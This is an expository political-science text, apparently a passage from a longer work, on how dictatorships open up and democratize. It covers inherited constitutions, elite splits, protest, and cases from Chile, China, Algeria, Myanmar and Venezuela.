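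Chilean voters rejected proposed new constitutions in 2022 and 2023, so the country still has Pinochet's 1980 constitution. But amendments have removed most of the provisions he included to protect himself.

### Do constitutions protect dictators?

Albertus and Menaldo tested their argument on 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. They recorded whether the new democracy began under a constitution written by the dictatorship, and whether the last dictator was exiled, imprisoned or killed within a year of leaving office.

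| | Transitions | Last dictator punished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited the dictatorship's constitution | 54 | 5 | 9% |
| Did not | 59 | 14 | 24% |

The gap remained after controlling for income, civil war, the dictator's time in office and regime type. Personal dictators fared worse than leaders of military or single-party regimes.

A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution may also be strong enough to escape punishment without its help. To address this, they used the age of the state and the strength of its legislature to predict which countries would inherit a constitution, and found that dictators tended to be punished less where one was more likely. This method works only if state age and legislative strength affect a dictator's fate solely through the constitution. That is hard to believe completely, since an old and capable state may also have courts and an army that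 restrain revenge.

The one-year limit is a more practical weakness. Under it, Pinochet, Álvarez and South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan count as unpunished, although Álvarez died a convicted prisoner and a court sentenced Chun to death in 1996, before the government commuted his sentence and released him. An inherited constitution may often delay punishment instead of preventing it. Their book partly addresses this by looking at how long dictators lived after leaving office, and reports that those with an inherited constitution lived 5.1% longer. But the model uses the logarithm of years, so the coefficient of 0.512 implies a difference of roughly 67%. That is surprisingly large for a sample of 76 people, and the analysis leaves out everyone who was still alive.

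The same book examines redistribution after 1950 by comparing countries with themselves over time. Democracies with inherited constitutions had governments smaller by 1.8 points of GDP than other democracies. Their social spending was 0.5 points lower, and they raised 0.6 points less from taxes on income, profits and capital gains. These moderate differences fit the idea that old elites accept democracy more easily when it will not tax them much. The evidence is weaker that democracies that wrote their own rules redistribute more than dictatorships. They spent only 0.3 points more on social programmes, a difference that could easily be chance.

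Counts of inherited constitutions depend on the coding. The 2014 article finds them in 54 of 113 transitions, and the 2024 paper by Albertus and colleagues finds them in 80 of 122. The nine additional transitions could raise the total only to 63, so the classification must have changed too. The later paper also reports that 31% of the democracies that inherited such a constitution have replaced it since 1950.

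### What dictators fear more than democracy

A dictator deciding whether to leave must compare democracy with the other ways his rule could end. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz distinguish three outcomes when a dictator falls: a colleague succeeds him and the regime survives, a rival group sets up a new dictatorship, or elected leaders take over. For some rulers, democracy may be the safest. Albertus and Menaldo cite research by Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans, who found that leaders are punished more often after losing power in dictatorships than in democracies. Debs argues that this gives military dictators in particular a reason to democratize. A new dictator has reason to fear a predecessor who knows how to organize a coup, while an elected government has other ways to protect itself.

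Personal dictators have less to gain from leaving because they have usually destroyed the parties and army hierarchies that could protect them afterward. Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue that these dictators are more likely to fight to the end because they expect to fare badly if they lose power.

### Trials, amnesties and the new democracy

Whether amnesties help democracy is a separate question from whether they help rulers leave. For a project with Tricia Olsen and Leigh Payne, Reiter coded 91 transitions in 74 countries between 1970 and 2004 in *Authoritarian Regime and Transition Type Dataset* (2009). Comparing these countries, the three found that neither trials nor amnesties alone improved human rights or democracy, but that countries with both did better. They suggest that amnesties keep the peace while trials show that the law applies to the powerful. Chile, where judges slowly narrowed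 an amnesty, looks much like this.

Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink view trials more favourably. In a 2010 study of countries in transition since 1980, they found less repression where there had been human rights prosecutions. But governments can usually prosecute officers only where the army is already weak, and we would expect less repression there even without trials. The same doubt applies to the combination of trials and amnesties.

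### Does international prosecution make exit harder?

A national amnesty does not bind foreign judges, one of whom had Pinochet arrested in London in 1998, or the International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002. Critics argue that the threat of prosecution abroad removes the best offer anyone can make to a ruler responsible for atrocities. Daniel Krcmaric found in 2018 that such leaders were about as likely as others to go into exile before Pinochet's arrest, and about six times less likely afterward. Albertus and Menaldo use Muammar Gaddafi as an example of the harm this can do. He refused offers of asylum in 2011, the court issued a warrant for him that June, and rebels killed him in October. His refusal can't be attributed to the court alone, because he had already seen Charles Taylor lose his asylum in Nigeria and face trial.

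Supporters of prosecution reply that closing off comfortable exile may also deter atrocities, because it gives rulers more reason to avoid crimes that would make them need it. Krcmaric's own argument allows for this deterrence. The overall effect of prosecution is therefore hard to measure, since nobody can count the massacres that rulers decided against.

Rulers also still go into exile. Bashar al-Assad, whom Albertus and Menaldo cited in 2014 as another ruler who would not leave, fled to Moscow in December 2024 when rebels reached Damascus. Bangladesh's Sheikh Hasina fled to India in August 2024, and a court in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence in November 2025. Neither Russia nor India belongs to the International Criminal Court. Both rulers left only after their security forces had stopped protecting them, and neither got anything in return for leaving.

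## Why do many openings stop short of democracy?

The eight transitions described so far all ended in free elections, but many rulers have opened their regimes and then stayed in power or called in the army. Thomas Carothers, who studied democracy aid at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that most such countries were not moving toward democracy, although Western aid agencies in the 1990s often described them as democracies in the making.

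### Carothers against the "transition paradigm"

Carothers (2002), in *The End of the Transition Paradigm*, attributed five assumptions to the American officials who planned this aid. In his account they had drawn them mainly from their own reading of events, and to a lesser extent from O'Donnell and Schmitter. He rejected each one:

1. **Any country leaving dictatorship is heading for democracy.** Officials called nearly 100 countries "transitional", including the war-torn Democratic Republic of Congo. Carothers replied that some had hardly changed and many had settled into a mixture of democracy and dictatorship.
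2. **Democratization happens in stages.** Hardliners and softliners divide, then the regime falls and a new government wins elections, and finally democracy takes root. Carothers objected that in Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico an organized opposition had pushed for gradual change over several elections, and softliners had not led it.
3. **Regular elections deepen democracy.** Nepal had held many since 1990 and often changed its government, yet its people had little sense that politicians answered to them.
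4. **A country's wealth and history matter little if its leaders want democracy.** The successes were mostly in Central Europe, East Asia and the south of South America, where countries were relatively rich or had some experience of party competition.
5. **The state already works.** About 20 countries in the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had to build national institutions from nothing, and their new rulers wanted to capture those institutions quickly, not limit them.

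Carothers judged that probably fewer than 20 of the 100 or so countries were clearly becoming well-functioning democracies or at least still making progress. He named 16, including six of the eight countries covered in the earlier sections. The other two, Spain and Portugal, had changed too early to be on his list. A theory that fits those eight countries may therefore fit only the minority of openings that succeeded.

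In a few countries, such as Belarus and Togo, the opening had failed. Carothers put most of the rest in a "gray zone" and described two common patterns there. In "feckless pluralism", parties take turns in office, but voters regard all of them as corrupt and useless. In "dominant-power politics", one group uses the state's money, jobs, media and police to make sure it keeps winning. The second pattern matters more here because it shows that rulers can liberalize without losing control.

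His estimate was one expert's judgement, and he gave no rule for deciding which countries counted. His objection to the stages also fits some of his own examples badly. South Korea's rulers conceded direct elections after three weeks of protest, and in Taiwan Lee Teng-hui pushed for reform from the top of the ruling party.

O'Donnell replied that scholars had been more careful than the aid officials, according to Carnegie's *Forum on The End of the Transition Paradigm* (2002). He had a good case, since he and Schmitter had written that a transition could end in a new dictatorship. The Georgian political scientist Ghia Nodia defended the paradigm as a way of measuring how far a country is from democracy, which he thought was still the only desirable goal. Kenneth Wollack and Gerald Hyman, who worked for organizations that provided the aid, argued that the aid was effective.

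*Reconsidering the Transition Paradigm* (Diamond, Fukuyama and colleagues 2014) shows political scientists still debating Carothers's critique of the paradigm a decade later. Donald Horowitz thought there had never been a paradigm, only some ideas about how democracy might come about, which others had pushed too far. He pointed out that Indonesia had democratized without a pact, and that in some countries nobody on either side can negotiate credibly. Larry Diamond thought Carothers had overemphasized starting conditions. In his view, a transition needs only a reasonably coherent state and elites who decide that democracy is in their interest.

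### Regimes that hold elections and tilt them

Many gray-zone countries are hybrid regimes, which hold multiparty elections but tilt or limit them too much to count as democracies. In 2002, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way named one type "competitive authoritarianism." Journal of Democracy's *What Is Competitive Authoritarianism?* quotes a definition in which people see elections and other formal institutions as the main route to power, but the government breaks the rules so often that the country falls short of democracy. The opposition can win, but it has to overcome hostile courts, biased news and harassment.

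Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, followed 35 of these regimes from 1990 to 2008 and explained their fates with three factors:

- **Linkage** is the density of a country's ties to the West, such as trade, migration, aid groups and officials who trained there.
- **Leverage** is how vulnerable a government is to Western pressure. A powerful patron elsewhere, which they call a "Black Knight", reduces it.
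- **Organizational power** is the strength of the ruling party and of the state, above all its police and army.

Where linkage to the West was high, as in Eastern Europe and the Americas, abuses brought rulers such serious consequences abroad that they gave up power instead of cracking down. Where it was low, the result depended mainly on organizational power. Rulers with strong parties and security forces stayed in power, while weaker ones were more likely to fall, especially if the West had leverage over them. But their successors often governed in the same way, so a change of government did not bring democracy.

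*The Myth of Democratic Recession* (Levitsky and Way 2015) suggests that many openings of the early 1990s were never attempts at reform. It uses the phrase "pluralism by default" for countries where opponents could compete because the government lacked the means to stop them. When the Cold War ended, many rulers lost their foreign backers and could no longer pay their soldiers. Cambodia's government was so short of money and isolated that it let the United Nations run the 1993 election. Once its finances recovered and foreign pressure faded, Prime Minister Hun Sen went back to repressing his rivals. Cameroon and Gabon dropped the presidential term limits that many observers had seen as democratic openings.

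These rulers behaved like the ruler in the liberalization game who refrains from repression only until it becomes feasible again. Such an opening can begin and end without a split between hardliners and softliners.

Levitsky and Way later had to extend their account to countries that had been democracies. In 2015 they still called Hungary "at worst, a borderline case" of breakdown. By 2020 it was one of their main examples, although it belonged to the European Union and had about as much linkage as any country could. Hungary shows that close ties to the West don't reliably protect a democracy, but it doesn't refute their earlier finding, which was about regimes that were already competitive authoritarian by the mid-1990s. Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, argue that competitive authoritarian regimes survived as Western influence declined partly because many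 autocrats are too weak to eliminate competition altogether. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, lost the election of April 2026, according to an editors' note in the article's Chinese translation.

### What usually follows a split in a ruling party

Del Río and Higashijima (2022), in *Elite Divisions, Party Origins, and Political Liberalization in Autocracies*, describe their study as the first cross-country test of whether splits lead to liberalization. They used expert ratings of how openly each party's leaders disagreed over strategy before each election between 1970 and 2020. Ruling parties had major divisions at 138 elections, and liberalization followed about 40% of these elections.

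That percentage means little unless we know how often united regimes also liberalize. Regimes that split may also have been weakening already, and that weakness could explain both the split and the opening. So they compared each regime that had just split with regimes that had not, weighting the second group to resemble the first in level of democracy, income, growth, type of party and other respects over the previous four years. If a regime rises by 0.05 on a scale of democracy within three years of a split, while the weighted group rises by 0.02, the estimated effect of the split is 0.03.

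On a scale from 0 to 1, an elite split raised the level of democracy by an estimated 0.016 in the year it occurred and by an average of 0.029 over the next three years. The researchers call this substantial because a typical variation on the scale is 0.07. The increase is still far too small to turn a dictatorship into a democracy, so the result supports O'Donnell and Schmitter only on how openings begin.

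Del Río and Higashijima found that the effect was about twice as large for ruling parties without what they call violent origins. For parties that began as revolutionary or independence movements, they could not distinguish it from zero. These parties account for 59 of the 129 splits in a table that sorts splits by party origin, so they were not more united. But in the years after a split, their governments responded differently, increasing physical repression, making it harder to form parties and reducing the opposition's independence. Del Río and Higashijima argue that a party that fought its way to power has an army tied to it and has often destroyed its rivals, so insiders who break away find few allies.

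The published version appeared in Comparative Political Studies in 2025. A summary, *Why Some Elite Splits Fail to Trigger Democratization*, reports that the effect is "significantly reduced" when the ruling party grew out of a "national struggle". This wording is more cautious than the working paper's about both the result and the parties, and it is probably better. Failing to detect an effect among 59 splits is weak evidence that there is none, and the working paper counted independence parties as having violent origins whether or not they had fought.

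The method also cannot rule out a hidden cause, such as a secret loss of confidence among the generals. Because the experts rated parties only at elections, the data cannot show whether a split came a few months before or after an opening.

### China, 1989

In 1989 the most senior softliner in China's Communist Party, which had won power in a civil war, was its general secretary, Zhao Ziyang. Students gathered in Beijing's Tiananmen Square after the death on 15 April of Hu Yaobang, a reformer whom party elders had removed two years earlier. On 26 April the party's newspaper called the protests "turmoil", following remarks by Deng Xiaoping, the country's real leader. Zhao wanted to soften that verdict, and on 4 May he said publicly that the party should meet the students' reasonable demands through democracy and law.

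On 17 May Deng met the party's five-man Standing Committee at his home. Zhao and one colleague opposed martial law, two members supported it, and the fifth did not take a clear side. *The Tiananmen Papers*, a collection of leaked documents whose authenticity some scholars dispute, describes a tied vote. Zhao said in his secretly recorded memoirs that there was no vote. Either way, Deng decided to impose martial law. On the night of 3 June the army shot its way into central Beijing, killing at least several hundred people. Zhao lived under house arrest until he died in 2005.

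Zhao was first vice-chairman of the commission that controlled the army, but the officers obeyed its chairman, Deng, who had been a commissar in the civil war. Zhao drafted a resignation letter and then withdrew it. Jaruzelski's threat to resign had worked in Poland a few months earlier, but nobody feared losing Zhao.

Some officers had doubts. General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing and went to prison for it. But other commanders did not follow him, so he resembled the lone defector in Przeworski's tipping argument.

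Zhao also had no partner outside the party. No student leader could make a promise on the movement's behalf and keep it, and the students who wanted to leave the square could not persuade the rest. It is also unclear whether a victory for Zhao would have brought democracy. He endorsed parliamentary democracy in his memoirs, but in 1989 he was asking for dialogue and a freer press, which would have been liberalization.

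### Algeria, 1988–1992

Algeria's softliners got much further. The National Liberation Front (FLN) had governed alone since winning independence from France in 1962. After soldiers killed hundreds of rioters in October 1988, President Chadli Bendjedid introduced a new constitution that allowed other parties. An Islamist party, the Islamic Salvation Front (FIS), won the local elections of June 1990. The government then drew up parliamentary constituencies and kept a two-round majority system, expecting both to help the FLN.

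The first round, on 26 December 1991, decided 231 of the 430 seats:

| Party | Share of valid votes | Seats won |
|---|---|---|
| FIS (Islamist) | 47% | 188 |
| FLN (ruling party) | 23% | 15 |
| Socialist Forces Front (secular opposition) | 7% | 25 |

The FIS needed only 28 of the remaining 199 seats for a majority. Like Poland's communists, Algeria's rulers had chosen a voting rule that magnified their defeat. Under a proportional rule, the FIS would have been the largest party but would probably have needed a coalition partner.

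Unlike Poland's communists, Algeria's generals rejected the election result. They forced Bendjedid to resign on 11 January 1992, and the second round was cancelled the next day. The army banned the FIS, and the civil war that followed killed perhaps 100,000 people or more.

Bendjedid had opened the regime without an agreement that the officers trusted. He seems to have been ready to govern alongside an FIS majority, but nothing protected the generals if the FIS later turned on them. The FIS was also a frightening partner because one of its leaders, Ali Belhadj, had denounced democracy as un-Islamic. By the time of the vote, the generals had imprisoned both him and the party's president, the people they might have negotiated with. The Socialist Forces Front opposed both the Islamists and a military takeover, but with 7% of the vote it was too small to be a useful ally.

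Defenders of the coup said that the FIS would have held no more elections. Critics replied that the president could still dissolve parliament and the army could still intervene if that happened. Nobody can settle this, because the FIS never governed, but the liberalization game offers an explanation for the generals' decision. They valued a transition that the FIS would control so little that they were willing to repress even at a high risk of civil war.

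### Myanmar, 2011–2021

Myanmar's generals tried to avoid such a surprise by writing the guarantees first. Their 2008 constitution gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and control of the defence, home affairs and border ministries. Amending it required more than three-quarters of the votes, so the army could block any change.

Thein Sein, a retired general, became president of Myanmar in March 2011. He freed political prisoners, relaxed censorship and let the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, enter parliament. Diamond, who visited Myanmar, saw hardliners and softliners on both sides, as the early theory described. In 2013 he thought the country could not become a democracy without a pact to change the constitution, but nobody made one. In August 2015 the ruling party removed its chairman, Shwe Mann, who had been working with Suu Kyi, while security forces surrounded its headquarters.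 Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy, won the election that November and replaced the softliners in office.

Myanmar's army shared power with Aung San Suu Kyi's government for five years. In November 2020 her party won 396 of the 476 seats contested, and the army's party won 33. The army's 166 reserved seats still let it block changes to the constitution, but electing a president took 333 of parliament's 664 votes, and the army and its party together had only 199. The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, was due to retire in July 2021. He claimed without good evidence that the vote was fraudulent, and on 1 February 2021 he seized power and arrested Suu Kyi.

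By then no softliners were in a position to stop him. Thein Sein's group had given up office without winning over the army command or building a party that could attract voters. Unlike South Korea's ruling party, Myanmar's generals had no future in free elections and could rely only on their veto. The guarantees that made the opening safe for the generals also left them with all the means to end it.

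Protests against the coup grew into a civil war. The junta dissolved Suu Kyi's party in 2023, then held elections in stages between December 2025 and January 2026, with no voting in many areas outside its control. The army's party won easily. The elections resembled the one in 2010, which her party had boycotted, but no similar opening followed.

Myanmar also shows a limit of del Río and Higashijima's explanation. China's and Algeria's ruling parties came out of wars, but the army created Myanmar's ruling party from an association it had set up in 1993. The army, not the party, dated back to the independence struggle.

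### Venezuela after Maduro

In 2002 Carothers thought Venezuela under Hugo Chávez was probably heading for dominant-power politics. Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, went further. In July 2024 the authorities declared him re-elected without publishing detailed results, while the opposition published tally sheets showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won by about two to one. Chile's opposition also had its own count in 1988, but Venezuela's commanders, unlike Chile's, backed the ruler against the opposition's count.

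American forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York for trial. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and her government soon began to free political prisoners. These first weeks look like liberalization without democracy, since the ruling party and the security forces still governed and voters had not chosen the new president. They are a poor example of the split that O'Donnell and Schmitter had in mind, because a foreign army removed the ruler and there is little evidence that insiders had turned against him first.

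In Panama in 1989, American troops removed the dictator, Manuel Noriega, and the opposition candidate whose election victory he had annulled that May became president. In Venezuela, the Americans left Maduro's government in charge, so the opening depended on what that government would concede and on how hard Washington pressed it to hold a free election.

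## Is it elites or crowds that bring democracy?

Del Río and Higashijima found that a split in a ruling party brings only a small gain in democracy on average. Many scholars think mass protest accounts for much of the remaining progress toward democracy, and some argue that it also causes the splits.

### The case for elites

The main argument for the elite view is still O'Donnell and Schmitter's claim that opponents alone cannot remove a united regime that is ready to shoot. The best evidence for it comes from failed protests, such as those in Beijing in 1989. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* examines 36 nonviolent revolts that changed a regime after 1945, and concludes that most succeeded only because the military permitted it. The new regimes were more democratic five and ten years later where the military had done least to topple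 the old ones. But all 36 revolts succeeded, so they cannot show how often protesters lost even though the army stood aside.

Huntington wrote that for democracy to come about, "some political leaders have to want it to happen", or at least take steps that may lead to it. By his count, rulers led or shared the lead in most transitions.

Supporters of this view accept that crowds matter but expect them to appear after softliners have made protest safer. Brazil's opening fits this order well, because Ernesto Geisel began it four years before the big strikes.

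### The case for crowds

In *Paths toward Democracy* (1999), Ruth Berins Collier argued that earlier writers had neglected unions and workers. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch 2023) cites her argument that popular mobilization helped create the elite splits in Spain and Peru, two standard examples of transitions that leaders negotiated. If she is right, the elite account starts too late, after protest had already helped divide the regime.

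Elisabeth Wood's *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) argues that insurgents in El Salvador and South Africa turned some of each regime's supporters into softliners by changing what they stood to lose from democracy. El Salvador's landowners had relied on the army to keep farm labour cheap. The civil war made their estates far less profitable, and many wealthy families moved into trade and finance, which did not need coerced labour. In South Africa, strikes and township revolts discouraged investment until business leaders pressed the government to negotiate.

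Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle studied the African protests of the early 1990s. Many African rulers governed by handing out jobs and money, and when the money ran out, students and civil servants protested, first about living standards and then for multiparty elections. Insiders divided mostly over who still had access to the spoils. Those who lost out joined the opposition, so softliners were often people the ruler had already pushed aside.

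The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered a reason for rulers to concede elections instead of money. A frightened elite can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know it may break the promise once the crowd goes home. Giving them the vote partly solves this commitment problem by making the promise more believable.

### Does protest make rulers change the regime?

Both sides can find countries that support their argument, so researchers have turned to data on all of them. Kim and Kroeger (2019), in *Conquering and coercing*, studied all authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2007 and proposed four ways in which nonviolent protest leads to democracy. The examples here are not theirs:

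- Protesters overthrow the regime and a democracy replaces it, as in Czechoslovakia in 1989.
- Rulers who fear for their survival concede reforms, as in South Korea in 1987.
- Protest divides the elite, and some of its members negotiate, as in Poland after the strikes of 1988.
- Protest brings a new leader to power within the regime, and the movement then wins concessions from him. In Indonesia, for example, President Suharto resigned in 1998 and his vice president called free elections.

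Kim and Kroeger call the first way conquering and the other three coercing. They estimated separately whether a regime broke down and whether a democracy or another dictatorship followed. Protest made breakdown more likely, but only nonviolent protest systematically raised the chance of democracy, and only violent protest systematically raised the chance of another dictatorship. They compared each regime with itself in other years, so features that never change, such as how a regime came to power, cannot explain these results. An economic crisis that causes both protest and collapse still could, although they tested for this kind of bias and thought it unlikely to matter much.

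*Citizen Action and Elite Responses* (Djuve and Knutsen 2025) covers only incumbent-led transitions, which people already in power steer at least partly. Elites seem most in control in these transitions, which make up about 35% of all regime changes since 1789. The data cover 173 countries from 1900 to 2019, according to *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen 2026). The yearly chance of an incumbent-led transition was under 2% without a mass movement in the previous year and between 3% and 5% with one. The gap remained after Djuve and Knutsen controlled for income, population, the regime's age, the size of the movement and fixed differences between countries.

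Protest therefore at least roughly doubles the risk, but the risk remains small. A yearly chance of 4% adds up to about 18% over five years, compared with about 10% for a yearly chance of 2%. Most rulers who face a mass movement do not change the regime in the following year, which supporters of the elite view would expect. But Djuve and Knutsen's result also means that a transition led from above may have started with protest from below.

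An incumbent-led transition can also make a country less democratic. Djuve and Knutsen found that nonviolent movements preceded incumbent-led changes both toward and away from democracy, while violent movements tended to precede only changes away from it. These include self-coups, in which a leader overrides the country's institutions to extend his own power. Violence can unite insiders and frighten the public into accepting a crackdown. In Peru in 1992, for instance, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress during a guerrilla war, and most Peruvians approved. Kiflemariam and Knutsen warn that the results for violent and nonviolent movements are less robust than the overall result.

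These averages fit Wood's argument badly, since El Salvador's insurgents fought a civil war. But in her account, the war led to democracy by changing how rich families made their money, which took years. Studies that look for a change soon after a protest would probably miss such a slow effect.

Hellmeier and Bernhard (2022), in *Mass Mobilization and Regime Change*, used experts' ratings of 170 countries and territories from 1900 to 2020, covering rallies for both democracy and autocracy. Openings were more likely to end in democracy when people mobilized for it, as O'Donnell and Schmitter expected. Mobilization for autocracy made a country less democratic. Pro-democratic protest was most common in regimes with intermediate levels of democracy, which suggests that people protest more where some freedom already exists.

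### Who protests, and with whom

The social make-up of a movement may matter as much as its size. *Joining forces* (Dahlum 2023) examines which social groups, such as peasants, industrial workers and the urban middle classes, took part in campaigns against authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2013. Movements that drew on more groups were more likely to overthrow the regime, and their size did not explain this. Dahlum expected such movements to divide regimes because their members are more likely to have relatives and friends among soldiers and officials. The 1987 protests in Seoul, where office workers known as the "necktie brigade" joined students, are an example of a movement that drew on several groups.

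Workers seem to matter especially, as Collier argued. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2022) reported on about 1,600 mobilization events in 72 transitions that followed nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2019. Worker mobilization during the transition made democracy more likely afterwards, while violent events and events with narrow, factional goals made it less likely.

Protesters may also need politicians who can turn their complaints into demands. Sato and Wahman (2019), in *Elite Coordination and Popular Protest*, analysed 169 elections in 74 electoral autocracies between 1991 and 2014. They found that popular protest and a united opposition were each more likely to bring democratic change when the other was present. The study concerns opposition leaders rather than factions of the regime, so it does not test the theory of elite splits.

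### Counting transitions one by one

In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Haggard and Kaufman tested Acemoglu and Robinson's theory by reading the history of each transition from 1980 to 2000. They looked for distributive conflict, in which poorer groups mobilize over economic grievances and pressure rulers into compromising or leaving. They found it in just over half of the transitions. With Terence Teo, they later extended the data to 2008 and published the sources and reasoning behind each judgement in *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (2016). They again found distributive conflict in about half of the 78 transitions.

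On this evidence, elites and crowds each account for about half of transitions. But protest of some kind may well have mattered in a larger share, because crowds that wanted only free elections or national independence do not count as distributive conflict.

In *Democracy by mistake* (2020), Treisman argues that both sides overstate how rational rulers are. He wrote a short history of each of 316 episodes of democratization since 1800, using eight definitions of the term, and rated how well each episode fitted several theories in which rulers choose democracy deliberately. He then judged whether rulers' mistakes had contributed. He counts a choice as a mistake if another available choice had a higher expected payoff given the real probabilities, whatever the ruler believed. In Przeworski's liberalization game, for example, a ruler who opens the regime because he overrates his power to repress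 makes such a mistake.

Depending on the definition of democratization, Treisman's results were:

| Explanation | Share of episodes it probably or very probably fitted |
|---|---|
| Rulers' mistakes contributed | 67–85% |
| At least one theory of deliberate choice | 22–39% |
| Compromise between deadlocked groups | 12–24% |
| Concessions that slipped out of the rulers' control | 8–12% |
| A secret democrat inside the regime | 7–12% |

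The categories overlap, and the last two rows are kinds of mistake. Those two rows are also Przeworski's two explanations of how a transition can begin, so each of his explanations accounts for only a small share of democratizations. Other mistakes include starting and losing a war, as Argentina's generals did, and calling and losing a vote, as Augusto Pinochet did.

Treisman's evidence supports the case for crowds in one respect, because many of the mistakes were misjudgements of how many people opposed the ruler or would act on their opposition. It only partly fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because unrest was common before democratization but few episodes matched the rest of their argument.

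Treisman makes no general causal claim, because he studied only cases that ended in democracy, and dictators who survive may make just as many mistakes. Knowing the outcome also makes it hard to judge the real probabilities fairly, since a failed gamble can easily look foolish in hindsight.

### A window from the 1980s to the 2010s

Most statistical studies of protest estimate a single effect on democratization for the whole period they cover. In 2026, Dahl and colleagues tested whether that effect changed between 1900 and 2019. They included campaigns for democracy with at least 1,000 participants, and treated each as active until two years after it ended. They counted a country as becoming a democracy when its score on an expert-rated index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, rose above 0.4.

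The standard model can be written as

log-odds of a transition = *a* + *θM* + *βx*,

where *M* is 1 if there is an active campaign and 0 if not, *x* stands for income, population and the regime's age, and *θ* is the effect of mobilization. The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance that a transition happens divided by the chance that it does not. Dahl and colleagues replaced the fixed *θ* with *θ*(*t*), a smooth curve that can rise and fall over the years.

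Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 2% chance of a transition in a year without protest. If *θ* is 1.5 in 1998, an active campaign raises the chance to about 8%. If *θ* is 0.2 in 2016, the same campaign raises it only to 2.4%. The estimate from a model with a single *θ* would fall somewhere in between and be wrong for both years.

The score used to compare the models rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity, and values nearer zero are better. The model with fixed effects scored −1037.4. Letting the effect of mobilization vary improved the score to −1020.0, while letting the effect of income, population or the regime's age vary improved it to −1032.8 at best.

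They found that the effect of mobilization on democratic transitions was:

- indistinguishable from zero for most of the twentieth century
- positive from the early 1980s, with a peak just before 2000
- no longer statistically significant by about 2014

More than 20 successful campaigns from the peak years would have to be counted as failures before the peak noticeably flattened, so the rise does not depend on a few famous successes. The later decline is less certain, because about ten more successes after 2010 would largely remove it.

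Mass mobilization threatened dictators long before the 1980s. For most of the twentieth century, dictators were more likely to lose power after mass mobilization, though another dictator usually replaced them. After 1945, coup attempts were also more frequent following mobilization. The link with coups faded by the mid-1990s, and the link with leaders losing power faded around 2010, so dictators have recently become better at surviving protest.

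Most of the evidence for crowds comes from inside this window. Wood's two transitions and the African protests that Bratton and van de Walle studied fall within it, as do most of the transitions described in earlier sections, from Brazil to Hungary. Haggard and Kaufman's data start in 1980. O'Donnell and Schmitter were writing in the early 1980s and relied heavily on the openings of the 1970s in Spain, Portugal, Greece and Brazil. Each side may have described its own period fairly well. But campaigns and transitions were both rare before 1980, so mobilization may have had an effect then that the data cannot detect. Dahl and colleagues also tested mobilization but not splits, and splits may have led to democracy more often in the same decades.

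The protest characteristics examined did not explain why protest's effectiveness changed over time. Average campaign size fell while protest was most effective and rose after 2010. The number of social groups taking part and the share of movements with coordinated leaders did not track effectiveness either. Physical repression also failed to match the pattern, since it declined overall from the 1970s. The timing of the changes in effectiveness changed little when any one region was left out.

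Dahl and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in what insiders expected to gain from reform. As the Cold War ended, fears of communism faded, foreign patrons became less willing to protect dictators, and repression brought heavier consequences abroad. Insiders who deserted a ruler then had reasons to support elections. After 2011, they often lacked such reasons. Egypt's generals abandoned Hosni Mubarak and two years later overthrew his elected successor, and the United States did not cut off aid. The explanation is tentative because data on insiders' incentives are scarce. If it is correct, crowds bring democracy only when insiders expect to gain from it.

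### Crowds and defectors together

Some researchers have stopped asking which side matters more and estimate the effect of the combination. Dahl and Gleditsch used coup attempts as a sign of division inside a regime and nonviolent campaigns for regime change as the measure of protest. They followed countries from 1950 to 2019 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. For countries that were not democracies, their estimates imply these changes in the year of the event:

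| Event | Predicted change in score |
|---|---|
| Coup attempt without mass protest | −0.6 |
| Mass protest without a coup attempt | +1.1 |
| Both together | +2.1 |

A split in the regime made a country less democratic on average when there was no protest, but strengthened the effect of protest when the two coincided. Dahl and Gleditsch attribute this to rulers' need for allies. A leader who has just taken power or nearly lost it fears his colleagues. If there is no mass protest, he can purge some of them and buy off the rest, but protest gives him reason to promise reform and seek popular support. The evidence for the combined effect is weaker than for protest alone because the data contain only 93 cases of a coup attempt and mass protest within a year of each other.

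Coups are a narrow measure of elite division, since most insiders who desert a ruler never attempt one. *Under pressure?*, a conference paper by Del Río, uses worldwide data on civilian and military defections from 1970 to 2022. He argues that insiders defect when they think they can turn unrest into votes for themselves, and finds that they defect when protest is nonviolent and includes several social groups. Civilian defections more often lead to reform, while military defections more often lead to abrupt regime change. The Brazilian politicians who left the government's party in 1984 fit his argument closely, because they had watched millions of voters rally against it.

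Pinckney (2021) compared the ways nonviolent movements have removed dictators over seventy years. Countries made the most democratic progress where the movement took the initiative and the transition was negotiated. Democracy may therefore advance most when crowds start the change and leaders on both sides negotiate the outcome.

### Which comes first?

Protests can divide a regime, and those divisions in turn encourage more protest. Insiders sometimes call people onto the streets themselves. Dahl and Gleditsch describe how Zimbabwe's army, after at first failing to make President Robert Mugabe resign in 2017, encouraged demonstrations that it would not previously have allowed.

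The cases in earlier sections do not follow a single order:

| Case | Visible division among insiders | Mass protest | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's opening | President against the security services, from 1974 | Service for Vladimir Herzog, 1975, then the strikes of 1978 | Division |
| Brazil's succession | Government party breaks up, mid-1984 | Rallies, early 1984 | Protest |
| South Korea | Commanders advise against martial law, mid-June 1987 | Marches from 10 June 1987 | Protest |
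| Poland | Central Committee fight over Solidarity, winter of 1988–89 | Strikes, spring and August 1988 | Protest |
| Hungary | Imre Pozsgay breaks ranks, January 1989 | Reburial of Imre Nagy, June 1989 | Division |
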